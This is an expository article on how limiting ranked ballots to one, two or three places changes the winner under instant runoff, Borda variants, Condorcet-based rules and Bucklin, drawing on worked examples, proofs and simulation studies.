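A single vote is more likely to elect the instant-runoff winner when more voters share a first choice. In *Potential for Concordance between Plurality and Instant-Runoff Election Algorithms*, Coleman, Higinbotham and Arroyo generated a million random three-candidate elections and counted each by plurality and by instant runoff. When the leader had only about a third of the first choices, the two methods agreed about half the time. Agreement rose with the leader's share and reached 100% at half the vote, because a candidate with a majority of first choices wins under both methods.

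A single vote also does well when only two candidates are serious. With three candidates, instant runoff can change the winner only if the runner-up gains enough votes from the last candidate's ballots to overtake the leader. If the leader is ahead by 10 points and the third candidate has 5% of the vote, the runner-up cannot catch up, whatever the second choices are. Coleman and colleagues accordingly see very little difference between the methods in a two-party system.

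*The Unexpected Consensus Among Voting Methods*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes work by Regenwetter and colleagues, who compared plurality, instant runoff, Borda and Condorcet on real ballots. The methods largely agreed, contrary to what two centuries of thought experiments had suggested. Single votes and longer ballots also agreed in 76.1% of real ranked elections, which is consistent with this finding but leaves many exceptions.

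### Burlington, 2009

The best-known exception is the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which used instant runoff. Kurt Wright, the Republican, was the plurality leader on first choices, followed by Bob Kiss, a Progressive, and Andy Montroll, the Democrat. Montroll was eliminated before the final round, and enough of the transferred ballots went to Kiss for him to beat Wright. But the rankings showed that Montroll was the Condorcet winner, because he would have beaten either of them head to head.

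An invented example in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* follows the same pattern. Of 480 voters, 180 rank A first, 170 rank B first and 130 rank C first. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated, and 50 of C's ballots go to A, 70 to B and 10 to neither, so B wins by 240 to 230. But C would have won head-to-head against either candidate, beating A by 250 to 220 and B by 260 to 190.

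Critics of instant runoff usually cite Burlington against it. *Split Cycle* (2020), which proposes a rule based on one-to-one comparisons, uses a simplified version in which the Democrat beats the Progressive until a third candidate joins, and then the Progressive wins. But single votes with the same first choices would have elected Wright, who lost to both of his main rivals one to one. The longer ballot prevented that, although instant runoff still failed to elect Montroll.

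A longer ballot doesn't always change the result in such a case. In Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House, Mary Peltola led on first choices and also won the instant runoff, although Nick Begich would have beaten her head to head. Some elections have no Condorcet winner. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race that McCune and Wilson analyse, the last three candidates were Yusra Arab with 3,236 votes, Robin Worlobah with 2,879 and Cam Gordon with 2,800. Gordon was eliminated, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. But Arab would have beaten Gordon, and Gordon would have beaten Worlobah, so each of the three loses to one of the others head to head.

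### Two ballots from the same voters

All these comparisons treat each voter's top-ranked candidate as their single vote. A few field experiments have collected both kinds of ballot from the same people, which avoids the fixed-preference assumption. French presidential elections suit these experiments because many candidates stand and the official first-round ballot is a single vote.

Such an experiment can't isolate the effect of ballot length if the second ballot asks for approvals or grades instead of a ranking, because the counting rule then changes too. The unofficial ballot doesn't affect the election result, so participants may take less care over it. Some may also have voted tactically on the official ballot, choosing someone other than their first choice.

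## Top-three ballots in an instant runoff

If each of the hundred voters ranks three candidates instead of five, A's 27 supporters hand in ballots reading ADE. The other 73 ballots all still name both B and C. An instant runoff then goes as follows:

| Count | A | B | C | D | E | Exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 27 | 24 | 22 | 14 | 13 | 0 |
| E out | 27 | 30 | 29 | 14 | – | 0 |
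| D out | 27 | 38 | 35 | – | – | 0 |
| A out | – | 38 | 35 | – | – | 27 |

The first three rows match the count with full rankings, and the two counts differ only after A is eliminated. With full rankings, A's 27 ballots pass to their fourth choice, C, who wins by 62 to 38. The top-three ballots have no fourth choice, so those 27 drop out of the count and B wins by 38 to 35. B has 52% of the 73 remaining ballots, but only 38% of the original 100.

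C's win on the full rankings isn't close. C needs at least 16 of the 27 ballots from A's supporters to beat B, because 15 would leave them tied at 50 each. C would still have won if 11 of those supporters had preferred B.

These ballots run out partly because A started strongly. A ballot stays with its first choice until that candidate is eliminated, and A was eliminated only after D and E. E was eliminated first, so all 13 of E's ballots moved to their second choice. Voters can run out of names because they like only minor candidates, but also because their favourite lasts several rounds and then loses.

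With two-place ballots, A's supporters would have written AD and B would have won by the same 38 to 35. The third place therefore does not change the result here, but C would have won if the ballot had a fourth place.

Dickerson and colleagues give a four-candidate example in which exhausted ballots reverse a much larger majority. Of 500 voters, 134 rank A first, 139 B, 107 C and 120 D. C is eliminated first, leaving A with 172 votes, B with 155 and D with 173, so B is eliminated next. On two-place ballots, all 155 of B's ballots are then exhausted, and D beats A by one vote. But 137 of those voters ranked A third, so A, who is also the Condorcet winner, wins by 309 to 191 when the ballot has a third place.

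### Which results a short ballot can change

A ballot that ranks k candidates still has at least one of them in the count until k candidates have been removed. Until then, it counts for the same candidate as the voter's full ranking would, because both begin with the same k names. The vote totals therefore match, and the first k removals are the same with top-k ballots as with full rankings, provided both counts break ties the same way. Voters who would have ranked fewer than k candidates don't affect this, since the limit leaves their ballots unchanged.

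A top-three ballot therefore can't elect any of the three candidates whom the full rankings would remove first. What else it can change depends on the size of the field:

- With four candidates, only one is left after three removals, so the winner is always the same.
- With five candidates, the same two reach the final round on both kinds of ballot. Only the result between them can change.
- With six or more, at least three candidates remain when ballots first run out. The missing votes can change who goes out fourth, and the full-ranking winner may not even reach the final.

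In a five-candidate race, the top-three limit changes the winner only if the runner-up leads among the exhausted ballots by more than the winner leads among the rest. In the hundred-voter election, C leads by 27 among the exhausted ballots and trails by three among the others.

A longer ballot isn't always better, even when every voter has a full ranking. Here is another electorate of one hundred:

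| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | C | B | D | E | A |
| 25 | A | D | E | C | B |
| 20 | B | C | D | E | A |
| 13 | D | B | C | E | A |
| 12 | E | B | C | D | A |

C wins on single votes with 30. In an instant runoff, E and D are eliminated first and all 25 of their ballots transfer to B, who then has 45 votes to C's 30 and A's 25. A is eliminated next. With full rankings, A's ballots transfer to C, who wins by 55 to 45. With top-three ballots, A's ballots list neither B nor C, so they don't transfer and B wins by 45 to 30. For these voters, single votes elect the same winner as full rankings but top-three ballots don't, because they are long enough to transfer E's and D's votes to B but too short to transfer A's votes to C.

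### How many different candidates can win

The same set of voter rankings can produce several winners as the ballot gets longer. In the original hundred-voter election, A wins when the ballot has one place, B when it has two or three, and C when it has four or five. With m candidates, ballots of length m−1 and m always give the same winner, so changing the length can produce at most m−1 different winners. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that this maximum is possible for every m ≥ 3.

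They illustrate it with 24 voters and four candidates. Many of the voters rank only one or two names.

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 5 | A |
| 2 | A D C B |
| 6 | B D A |
| 6 | C |
| 3 | D B |
| 2 | D C |

With single votes, A wins with 7 against 6 for B, 6 for C and 5 for D.

With two places on the ballot, D goes out first. Three of D's ballots pass to B and two to C, which makes the totals 9 for B, 8 for C and 7 for A. A, who led on first choices, is now last and goes out. Two of A's ballots name a second choice, but it is D, who is already out, so no votes transfer and B beats C by 9 to 8.

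With three places, the count is the same until A is eliminated. The two ballots that previously ran out now go to C, who beats B by 10 to 9. A fourth place makes no difference, so three of the four candidates can win, depending on the length of the ballot. The result between B and C depends on two of the 24 ballots, and only because those two rank D second.

The general construction works the same way. Tomlinson and colleagues keep the candidates almost tied, with one of them a single vote ahead. Each elimination transfers just enough ballots to put the next intended winner in first place and the next candidate to be eliminated in last. These ballots rank candidates who have already been eliminated above the one who receives the transfer, so the transfer happens only if the ballot is long enough to include that candidate. With any shorter ballot, the current leader stays ahead and wins.

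Researchers have proved that a sequence of winners, one for each ballot length, is possible if and only if the winner at each length k is not among the first k candidates removed on the longest ballots. Those candidates can't win at length k because the first k removals depend only on the top k places of each ballot. With five candidates, there are four possible winners at length one, three at length two, two at length three and one at length four, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 sequences. With m candidates there are (m−1)! sequences, or almost 40 million for twelve candidates. In some of them, one candidate wins at every odd length and another at every even length.

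The winner at one ballot length is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of who would win at the next. Even if C wins with both two-place and four-place ballots, another candidate might win with three-place ballots.

### How many voters it takes

The smallest possible case has three candidates and nine voters: four vote for A only, three vote for B only, and two rank C first and B second. A wins on single votes, but B wins 5 to 4 once C's ballots can transfer. For m candidates, where m is greater than three, Tomlinson and colleagues state that at least 2m² − 2m voters are needed to produce m−1 different winners across ballot lengths, or 24 voters for four candidates. They allow ties during the count as long as no tie-break affects who wins.

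The argument starts from the fact that all but one of the candidates must win at some ballot length. The candidate removed first can't win at any length, so that candidate must be the exception. In the 24-voter example, this is D. The candidate removed second can't win when ballots have two or more places, so that candidate must be the single-vote winner, A. A therefore has to fall from first place to last among the remaining candidates as soon as D's ballots transfer.

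This puts a minimum on D's support. A begins at least one vote ahead of each of the other m−2 candidates, so each of them needs at least two of D's ballots to overtake A, and D must have at least 2(m−2) first choices. Tomlinson and colleagues add one more ballot, arguing that the two-place winner must already lead the remaining candidates at this point, which raises D's minimum to 2(m−2) + 1. The other m−2 candidates each need at least one more first choice than D, and A needs at least two more. For four candidates, the minimum number of ballots is therefore 5 + 6 + 6 + 7 = 24, and in general it is 2m² − 2m.

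The added ballot isn't actually necessary. The two-place winner can also move ahead one step later, when A goes out and the second choices on A's ballots count. These 20 ballots do it:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 3 | A |
| 1 | A B |
| 2 | A D C |
| 5 | B |
| 5 | C |
| 2 | D B |
| 2 | D C |

With single votes, A wins with 6, against 5 each for B and C and 4 for D. When voters rank two candidates, D is eliminated first, and D's ballots raise B and C to 7 each. A is then eliminated with 6. The AB ballot goes to B, the other five A ballots have no remaining choices, and B wins 8 to 7. When voters rank three candidates, the two ADC ballots go to C, who wins 9 to 8. The same 20 voters therefore produce a different winner at each ballot length, so the stated minimum of 24 voters is too high.

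Without the extra ballot, the rest of the argument holds and gives a minimum of 2m² − 3m voters. This is 20 for four candidates, which the example shows to be exact, and 9 for three candidates, which Tomlinson and colleagues treat as a special case. The larger number, 2m² − 2m, is still useful because their construction shows that this many voters are always enough to produce any of the possible sequences when there are more than three candidates. With twelve candidates, that is 264 voters.

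In larger fields, the general construction keeps most of the candidates tied with one another, which might make its results look like a product of the ties. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore proved the result again for elections in which no two candidates ever have equal votes at any stage. Every sequence that was possible before is still possible, but the electorate has to be larger:

(2m³ − 5m² + 3m) / 2.

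For four candidates this is 30 voters, and for twelve it is 1,386, far fewer than in most public elections. The voters also don't need an enormous variety of opinions, since about 3m different ballots are enough to produce m−1 winners. These cases are unusual because the vote totals have to stay extremely close, and in the right order, through every round.

### Voters on a left–right line

Real preferences usually have some structure. A profile is single-peaked if the candidates can be put in an order, typically from left to right, such that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Voters can have different favourites, but the same order must work for all of them.

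With five or more candidates, single-peaked preferences make m−1 different winners impossible. As before, the candidate removed first would have to transfer enough ballots for everyone else to overtake the leader. But that candidate's supporters must all rank one of its two neighbours second, so only two candidates can gain votes when at least three would need to.

Tomlinson and colleagues get the same result for single-crossing preferences, where the voters, rather than the candidates, can be lined up in order. For any two candidates, the voters who prefer one are all at one end of the line and those who prefer the other are at the other end. The supporters of the first candidate removed can't have three different second choices, because the middle one of the three would have no first choices and would have been removed earlier.

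Several winners are still possible, though. Suppose six candidates stand in the order L, f, M, g, h, R, where the lower-case letters are minor candidates, and 18 voters cast these ballots:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 5 | L |
| 4 | M |
| 4 | R |
| 2 | f M |
| 3 | g h R |

When voters name only one candidate, L wins with 5 votes. When they rank two, the ballots from voters at f transfer to M, who wins with 6. The ballots from voters at g list only g and h, so they stop counting once both are eliminated. When voters rank three, the ballots from g transfer to R, who wins with 7. Voters at g need the third place to include R because h is closer to them and they rank it ahead of R.

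This is the smallest case of a construction that gives w different winners with w(w+1)/2 candidates and three times as many voters as candidates. Ten candidates can produce four winners this way, and 55 can produce ten. The number of winners grows roughly with the square root of the number of candidates, m. Nobody has shown that this is the most that single-peaked preferences allow, and the maximum could be as high as m−2. Tomlinson and colleagues have no comparable construction for single-crossing preferences.

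### When every voter ranks everyone

The constructions above rely on ballots that stop early. In the 24-voter example, five of A's seven voters name nobody else. If those five had lower preferences and the ballot recorded them, their votes could transfer when A is eliminated and change the intended result. The theorem on winner sequences therefore doesn't show what happens when all voters have full rankings.

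A construction by Tomlinson and colleagues settles the shorter half of the ballot lengths. It adds candidates whom no voter ranks first, so they are eliminated immediately, and uses them to fill the places left empty on the original ballots. If half of the m candidates are of this kind, full rankings behave like partial ones for ballot lengths up to about m/2, which gives up to about m/2 different winners.

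The researchers used a computer to look for more examples. With five candidates, 12 combinations of removal orders across the different ballot lengths could give four different winners. Each combination gives a list of inequalities requiring the candidate removed in each round to have fewer votes than everyone still in the race. The unknowns are the numbers of voters holding each of the 120 possible rankings. The researchers used linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under such constraints, to find the smallest electorate that satisfies the inequalities. The solution usually contains fractions of voters, so they rounded it and checked that the result still worked.

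The search found full-ranking profiles with m−1 winners for every number of candidates m from four to ten. The profiles have 29 voters for four candidates, 55 for five and 161 for seven. The figures for five, six and seven candidates are the smallest possible if no two candidates ever tie for last place. With eight or more candidates, there were too many rankings for a complete search, so the examples are probably larger than necessary. The one for ten candidates has 4,855 voters.

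With five candidates, 55 voters with complete rankings can elect four different people depending only on whether the ballot has one, two, three or four places. Tomlinson and colleagues conjecture that, with full rankings, m candidates can produce m−1 different winners for any m, but they have no proof for more than ten candidates. It is also unproved whether full rankings allow every winner sequence that partial rankings do.

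### How often the winner changes in simulations

These examples need carefully arranged votes, so they don't show how likely a changed winner is. Tomlinson and colleagues also simulated elections with up to 40 candidates. One set of simulations used random rankings from 1,000 voters, and the other used voters spread evenly along a line.

With random rankings, the chance that a three-place ballot elects the full-ranking winner falls steadily as the field grows, and first drops below 50% at 12 candidates. That is still far better than the one-in-12 chance of picking the winner at random.

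A rough calculation helps to explain the decline. When two candidates are left, a top-three ballot has run out if all three of its names are among the m−2 who have gone. If all rankings are equally likely, the share of such ballots is about

(m−3)(m−4) / (m(m−1)).

| Candidates | Top-three ballots exhausted by the final |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 42% |
| 12 | 55% |
| 20 | 72% |

The real shares would be slightly lower, because eliminated candidates tend to be a little less popular. With 12 candidates, roughly half the voters would still have no say between the last two. The missing ballots can also affect earlier rounds, and so change who the last two are.

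Top-three ballots do worse in the line model than with random rankings. Agreement with the full-ranking winner first falls below 50% at nine candidates instead of 12. One likely reason is that voters whose three nearest candidates have all been eliminated tend to be close together on the line, and most of them would have preferred the same remaining candidate. A's supporters in the hundred-voter election are an extreme case, since all 27 would have gone to C. With random rankings, the lower preferences on exhausted ballots split more evenly and partly cancel out.

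When candidates are arranged on a line, agreement with the full-ranking winner rises sharply once the ballot reaches about half the number of candidates, and ballots longer than that almost always elect the same winner. Part of the reason is probably that a voter's top choices are always next to each other on the line, so a ballot ranking more than half the candidates must include the middle one. Such a ballot cannot run out while the middle candidate is still in the race. With random rankings, agreement rises gradually with each extra place.

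A top-three ballot lets voters rank more than half of the candidates in a field of five, but only a quarter in a field of twelve. The limit is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many candidates are running.

The extreme results were rare in both models. With up to ten candidates, the average profile had about two different winners across all ballot lengths, although nine are possible with ten candidates. The average reached four only at around 40 candidates, and no simulated profile had ten or more winners with fewer candidates than about that. First cutting the ballots to random lengths reduced the number of winners slightly. But two winners were common throughout, so ballot length can change the result without preferences as carefully arranged as those in the proofs.

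On average, the line model produced about as many different winners as random rankings did. Its single-peaked preferences rule out the most extreme cases, but those cases are too rare to affect the average much.

Earlier simulations had found that shorter ballots often changed the winner in smaller fields. In *The prevalence and consequences of ballot truncation in ranked-choice elections*, Kilgour, Grégoire and Foley (2020) simulated elections with four, five and six candidates, using both random rankings and a spatial model. Dickerson and colleagues report the study's main results for two-place ballots. With random rankings, the winner differed from the full-ranking winner in about 20% of elections with four candidates, 30% with five and 40% with six. The spatial model gave similar figures.

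With four candidates, both ballots produce the same final pair, yet in about one election in five the ballots that had run out were enough to reverse the result between those two candidates. A three-place ballot would have prevented this with four candidates, and with five it could have changed only the result of the final.

In the spatial model with six candidates, Kilgour and colleagues found that the same candidate won at every ballot length in about 45% of elections. There were two different winners, depending on ballot length, in about 55% and three in about 5%. (These figures are approximate, so they add up to more than 100%.) A few elections had four winners, one short of the five that Tomlinson and colleagues later proved possible. The most winners seen in the simulations with four and five candidates was also one short of the maximum.

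Kilgour and colleagues also checked how often a two-place instant runoff elected the Condorcet winner when there was one. With random rankings, it did so less than 80% of the time for every field size they tested. Some of those failures come from the counting rule, since an instant runoff can eliminate a Condorcet winner even with full rankings, as it did in Burlington.

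## Top-three ballots under points and one-to-one comparisons

Unlike an instant runoff, a points count has to give candidates missing from a ballot some score, even if it's zero. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) notes that Borda rules have no obvious way to do this.

### What an unranked candidate is worth

Candidates left off a ballot commonly get either zero points or the average of the points for the unfilled places. Under a third method, the modified Borda count, a ballot with k names gives k points to the first, k−1 to the second and so on down to 1 for the last, and nothing to the others. With five candidates and three places filled, the three methods give 4-3-2-0-0, 4-3-2-0.5-0.5 and 3-2-1-0-0.

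*Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) uses the same three scales for a ballot of this size. The Irish Green Party elects its chair by the modified count, according to *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (Narodytska and Walsh, 2014). Papers use the names inconsistently. Ayadi and colleagues, for instance, call the zero treatment the "modified Borda count".

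For the hundred voters, the totals are:

| Points by place | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking: 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 108 | 230 | 254 | 242 | 166 |
| Zero: 4, 3, 2, 0, 0 | 108 | 230 | 227 | 229 | 106 |
| Average: 4, 3, 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 144.5 | 243.5 | 240.5 | 235.5 | 136 |
| Modified: 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 81 | 157 | 154 | 142 | 66 |

C wins on full rankings, and B wins under all three treatments of the top-three ballots.

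The zero treatment removes the one point for fourth place. No voter ranks A or B fourth, so their totals don't change, but C loses 27 points and goes from 24 points ahead of B to 3 behind. Averaging produces the same gap by taking 13.5 points from C and giving 13.5 to B. B and C are missing from the same 27 ballots, so B stays 3 points ahead of C however many points an unranked candidate gets. The treatment matters more for D, who is missing from only 13 ballots and comes second when unranked candidates get nothing.

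The result of the zero treatment also depends on whether Borda points run from m−1 down to 0 or, as in some versions, from m down to 1. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) uses the higher scale. With full rankings the choice makes no difference, because the higher scale gives every candidate one more point per voter. On the top-three ballots, the zero treatment with the higher scale gives 5, 4, 3, 0 and 0, so the extra point goes only to candidates whom the voter has named. More voters name D than anyone else, 87 against 73 each for B and C, and D wins with 316 points to B's 303 and C's 300. The other two treatments give the same result on either scale.

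The three treatments differ more when there are more candidates. With twelve candidates, a first place is still worth three times a third place under the modified count, but about 1.2 times with zero points and an effective 1.4 times with averaging. The zero treatment therefore comes close to counting how many voters put a candidate anywhere in their top three.

### Two candidates at a time

With the unranked candidates on each ballot tied for last place, seven of the ten one-to-one contests in the example come out exactly as they did with full rankings. The other three change:

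| Contest | Full rankings | Top-three ballots |
|---|---|---|
| B against C | 38–62 | 38–35 |
| D against A | 73–27 | 60–27 |
| E against A | 73–27 | 13–27 |

B now beats every other candidate and is the apparent Condorcet winner. E has replaced A as the apparent Condorcet loser, because 60 of the voters who prefer E to A rank them fourth and fifth, and the ballot doesn't record that preference.

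B's victory over C depends on 73 ballots. If a win required support from more than half of all voters, the contest between them would have no winner, and B and C would tie with three wins each.

Several rules use the results of these contests. Copeland's rule elects the candidate with the most wins, counting a tie as half a win. Ranked pairs takes the contests from most to least decisive and accepts each result unless it would create a cycle. Schulze's rule compares chains of victories. The Free Software Foundation Europe uses it and, as Narodytska and Walsh report, treats unranked candidates as tied for last. All three rules elect the Condorcet winner if the ballots show one, so here they elect B.

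The maximin rule elects the candidate whose lowest vote total across the one-to-one contests is highest. With full rankings, it also always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, because that candidate must have more than half the votes in every contest. This is no longer guaranteed when some ballots don't count in a contest. B's lowest total is 38, against C, while D never gets fewer than 41. So maximin, in the form that Ayadi and colleagues use for short ballots, elects D, who loses to both B and C.

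Averaging the missing places is equivalent to leaving unranked pairs uncompared. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021) prove in *The Borda class* that the averaged Borda count ranks candidates by the sum of their one-to-one margins. B beats C by 3, D by 18, E by 20 and A by 46, for a sum of 87. B's averaged total exceeds the average of 200 by half that sum, or 43.5.

### Whose missing rank changes the winner

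All the changes of winner in the example come from one missing rank, the fourth place of A's 27 supporters. Suppose only those voters had room for a fourth name. C would then beat B one to one by 62 to 38, and would also win every points count:

| Treatment | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 230 | 254 | 229 |
| Average | 230 | 254 | 235.5 |
| Modified | 157 | 181 | 169 |

Letting the other 73 voters rank a fourth candidate instead wouldn't help C. Their ballots already rank both B and C, so B would still beat C by 38 to 35 and finish 3 points ahead, however unranked candidates are scored. If unranked candidates get zero points, D would overtake both with 242 points.

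All 27 of A's supporters preferred C to B, but averaging gives B and C equal points from them. That would be about right if half had preferred each.

### Ballots of different lengths

If every voter ranks exactly three candidates, every ballot gives the same total number of points. The totals can differ when some voters rank only one or two. Fox and Bruyns object to the zero treatment and the modified count for this reason, and they favour averaging. With five candidates and their higher scale, a complete ballot gives 15 points. A three-name ballot gives 12 under the zero treatment, 6 under the modified count and 15 under averaging.

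An example shows who gains from each treatment. Two voters name only X, one ranks YZX and one ranks ZYX. All three one-to-one contests are tied.

| Treatment | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Modified | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The zero treatment favours X, whose supporters cast short ballots, and the modified count favours the candidates whose supporters ranked everyone.

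Giving unranked candidates zero points can elect a candidate who loses every one-to-one comparison. Terzopoulou and Endriss describe an example with nine voters and four candidates. Four voters name only W, and the other five rank all four candidates with W last, so W loses each comparison by 5 to 4. W nevertheless wins on points, with 12 against 10 for each of the others. If unranked candidates instead receive the average of the remaining points, the other three get 14 each and W loses.

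The averaged count can never elect a candidate who loses every recorded contest, because that candidate's margins are all negative and the margins of all the candidates add up to zero. This guarantee covers only the contests recorded on the ballots. A is the Condorcet loser on the full rankings but wins the averaged count when each voter names only one candidate.

The treatment of unranked candidates would have mattered in the 2022 election for an Oakland school director. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) recounts the ballots for the three main candidates under two versions of Borda. Resnick, who had the most first choices, wins if unranked candidates get no points. Hutchinson, the instant-runoff winner, wins under the "optimistic" version, which gives every unranked candidate the points for the next free place. A ballot that ranks only one candidate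 then gives the three candidates 2, 1 and 1 points instead of 2, 0 and 0, which halves the advantage it gives its first choice.

The optimistic version is the modified Borda count on a different scale. Subtracting m−k−1 from every candidate's points on a ballot with k names converts the optimistic scores to modified Borda scores. Because there is no standard way to treat partial ballots, McCune and Wilson report three Borda variants whenever their data include such ballots.

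### What the axioms settle

Another way to choose between the treatments is to list properties that a rule should have and work out which rules have them all. Ayadi and colleagues prove that a rule for top-k ballots is a scoring rule, with fixed points for each of the k places and one fixed score for everybody unranked, if and only if it meets four conditions:

- **Neutrality:** it treats all candidates alike.
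- **Anonymity:** it treats all voters alike.
- **Reinforcement:** if two separate groups of voters would elect the same candidate, so do the two groups together.
- **Continuity:** enough copies of one group's ballots can outweigh any other group.

Young proved this for full rankings in the 1970s, and the new proof uses that result. Any top-k rule that meets the four conditions can be applied to full rankings by first cutting each ranking to its top k places. This gives a rule for full rankings that meets the same conditions, so by Young's theorem it is a scoring rule. Since the order of candidates below kth place never affects the winner, all those places must earn equal points.

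Reinforcement is the condition that excludes most methods based on one-to-one contests. One such method elects whoever wins the most contests outright. If three voters cast the top-three ballots PQS, RPQ and QRP in a race that also includes T, then P, Q and R tie because each beats three rivals. A fourth voter who ranks PQR would, alone, elect P. P is therefore a winner in both groups and the only winner in the second, so reinforcement requires P to be the only winner when the groups combine. But in the combined count P ties with R and Q beats R, which leaves P and Q tied with three wins each. Terzopoulou and Endriss give this example with a complete fourth ballot.

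The theorem leaves open how many points an unranked candidate gets and whether the steps between places are equal, as they are in the Borda count. Terzopoulou and Endriss narrow the choice with two more conditions. Monotonicity requires that moving a candidate up a ballot helps that candidate. The other condition requires the rule to treat a group of candidates alike if every voter ranks them above all the rest and all the one-to-one contests within the group are tied. With both conditions added, the ranked candidates must get m−1, m−2 and so on, as in the ordinary Borda count, and an unranked candidate must get fewer points than the last ranked one. Terzopoulou and Endriss call the remaining rules the Borda class.

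Within that class, Terzopoulou and Endriss find one distinguishing property for each treatment. The zero treatment is the only one where an unranked candidate's score doesn't depend on how many others are unranked. The optimistic treatment is the only one that gives the last candidate on a ballot the same score as if the voter had left that candidate off. Averaging is the only one that always produces a tie between all the candidates when every one-to-one contest is tied. Each property sounds reasonable, but no rule in the class has all three.

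### Counting down from the top and up from the bottom

A Bucklin count starts with first choices, then adds second choices, then third, and so on, until a candidate's total reaches a majority of the ballots cast. The candidate with the highest total at that point wins. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* describes a stopping rule of this kind. In the hundred-voter profile, the count stops after second choices are added, with B on 60 and C on 59, so B wins with both full rankings and top-three ballots.

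Short ballots work well with the Bucklin method. With m candidates, the average candidate has votes from r/m of the voters after r places are counted, so someone must have a majority once r is more than half of m. With five candidates, this happens by the third place at the latest, so top-three ballots always elect the same Bucklin winner as full rankings if voters fill all three places. With twelve candidates, the count may need to go as far as the seventh place, but top-three ballots still determine the winner if any candidate reaches a majority within three places.

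Rules that rely on last places can't be applied directly to top-three ballots with five candidates, because those ballots don't show who is last. Anti-plurality, for example, elects the candidate with the fewest last places. Counting every unranked candidate as last would elect D, who is missing from only 13 ballots, whereas the full rankings produce a three-way tie between C, D and E. In *Voting with Partial Orders*, Endriss and Fioravanti (2024) study which extensions of plurality and anti-plurality to incomplete preferences satisfy which axioms. McCune and Wilson leave out their results on last places when ballots are partial.

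### How often the winner stays the same

Ayadi and colleagues also compared shortened ballots with full rankings under the harmonic rule, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Nauru uses this rule, known as the Dowdall system, to elect its parliament.

The table gives success rates for seven candidates and 500 voters in the Mallows model, where a higher φ means voters agree less.

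| Rule | φ = 0.8, k = 1 | φ = 0.8, k = 2 | φ = 0.9, k = 1 | φ = 0.9, k = 2 | φ = 1, k = 1 | φ = 1, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 97% | over 99% | 86% | 95% | 74% | 86% |
| Borda | 96% | 99% | 77% | 87% | 40% | 58% |
| Instant runoff | 94% | 97% | 76% | 85% | 47% | 59% |
| Ranked pairs | 96% | 99% | 75% | 86% | 39% | 52% |
| Maximin | 96% | 98% | 75% | 87% | 39% | 53% |
| Copeland | 95% | 98% | 73% | 84% | 32% | 43% |

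At φ = 0.7, every rule scored 100% with this many voters, even with single votes. At φ = 0.9, adding a second name to the ballot raised scores by 8 to 12 percentage points.

Apart from the harmonic rule's lead, most of the differences between rules at φ = 0.8 and 0.9 are small enough to be due to chance. Even the figures at φ = 1 need some caution. For instant runoff with two-place ballots, the success rate is 58%, 50%, 61%, 50% and 59% as the electorate grows from 100 to 500 voters. Sampling error in 1,000 profiles shouldn't produce swings that large.

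The harmonic rule does best because it gives little weight to the order of the lower places. Ayadi and colleagues say more generally that short ballots predict a rule's winner better when its points are closer to plurality's. With seven candidates and two-place ballots, the harmonic points for the missing places run from 1/3 to 1/7, a difference equal to 22% of the full range from first to last. Under Borda they run from 4 to 0, or 67% of the range.

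For a fuller comparison, we can replace the points for the missing places with their average and measure how much of the original variance between places remains. A single vote keeps 84% of it under the harmonic rule and 38% under Borda, while two-place ballots keep 96% and 64%. These shares follow the same pattern as the success rates at φ = 1.

The test compares each rule only with itself, so a high success rate doesn't mean that a rule elects better candidates. Plurality would score 100% at every ballot length because it uses only first-place votes. Shortening the ballot can also change the harmonic rule's winner. In the hundred-voter profile, the rule elects C from full rankings, by 51.9 points to B's 51.7, but elects B from top-three ballots.

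Elections with more candidates need longer ballots unless voters agree strongly. With 20 candidates, 2,000 voters and φ = 0.9, the harmonic rule needed about six places to identify the full-ranking winner reliably, and the other rules needed about eight. The number of voters also matters. At the same φ, the averaged Borda count needed ballots with about 70% of the places to pick the full-ranking winner in all 1,000 profiles when there were 1,000 voters, but about 40% with 2,000 voters. When voters had no shared order (φ = 1), only ballots with m−1 places always produced the full-ranking winner.

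That test is very strict, because one failure in a thousand rules out a ballot length. Ayadi and colleagues also compared the two winners' full scores and found that the average loss was far smaller than the largest possible loss.

Picking the right winner is harder in very small electorates. With 15 voters, seven candidates and φ at 0.9 or 1, Copeland's rule did worst, while the harmonic rule almost always picked the right winner once ballots had four places.

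Results from the Dublin North ballots were similar. In samples of 50 voters with twelve candidates, top-three ballots gave the full-ranking winner about 92% of the time under the harmonic rule, 82% under instant runoff and 75% under the other rules. In simulations by Tomlinson and colleagues, which used random rankings and the same number of candidates, the figure for instant runoff was just under 50%. Agreement among the Dublin voters probably explains part of the difference.

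All the rules reached 100% as the samples grew to 2,000 voters, and the scoring rules tended to need fewer voters to do so. But all the samples came from the same constituency, where short and long ballots happen to favour the same candidate under each rule. In a constituency where they favoured different candidates, larger samples would make short ballots more likely to pick the wrong winner.

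## How often shorter ballots change the winner in real elections

Dickerson and colleagues ran the largest test of ballot length on real votes. They took 1,171 elections with no first-round majority and no restrictive ranking limit, cut the ballots to one place, then two, and so on, and compared each instant-runoff winner with the winner on the ballots as voters had filled them in. (On the journal's website, the abstract by Dickerson and colleagues gives 1,183 elections, but the published article and its tables use 1,171.)

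| Places on the ballot | Elections tested | Same winner | Different winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,171 | 76.1% | 280 |
| 2 | 1,139 | 89.7% | 117 |
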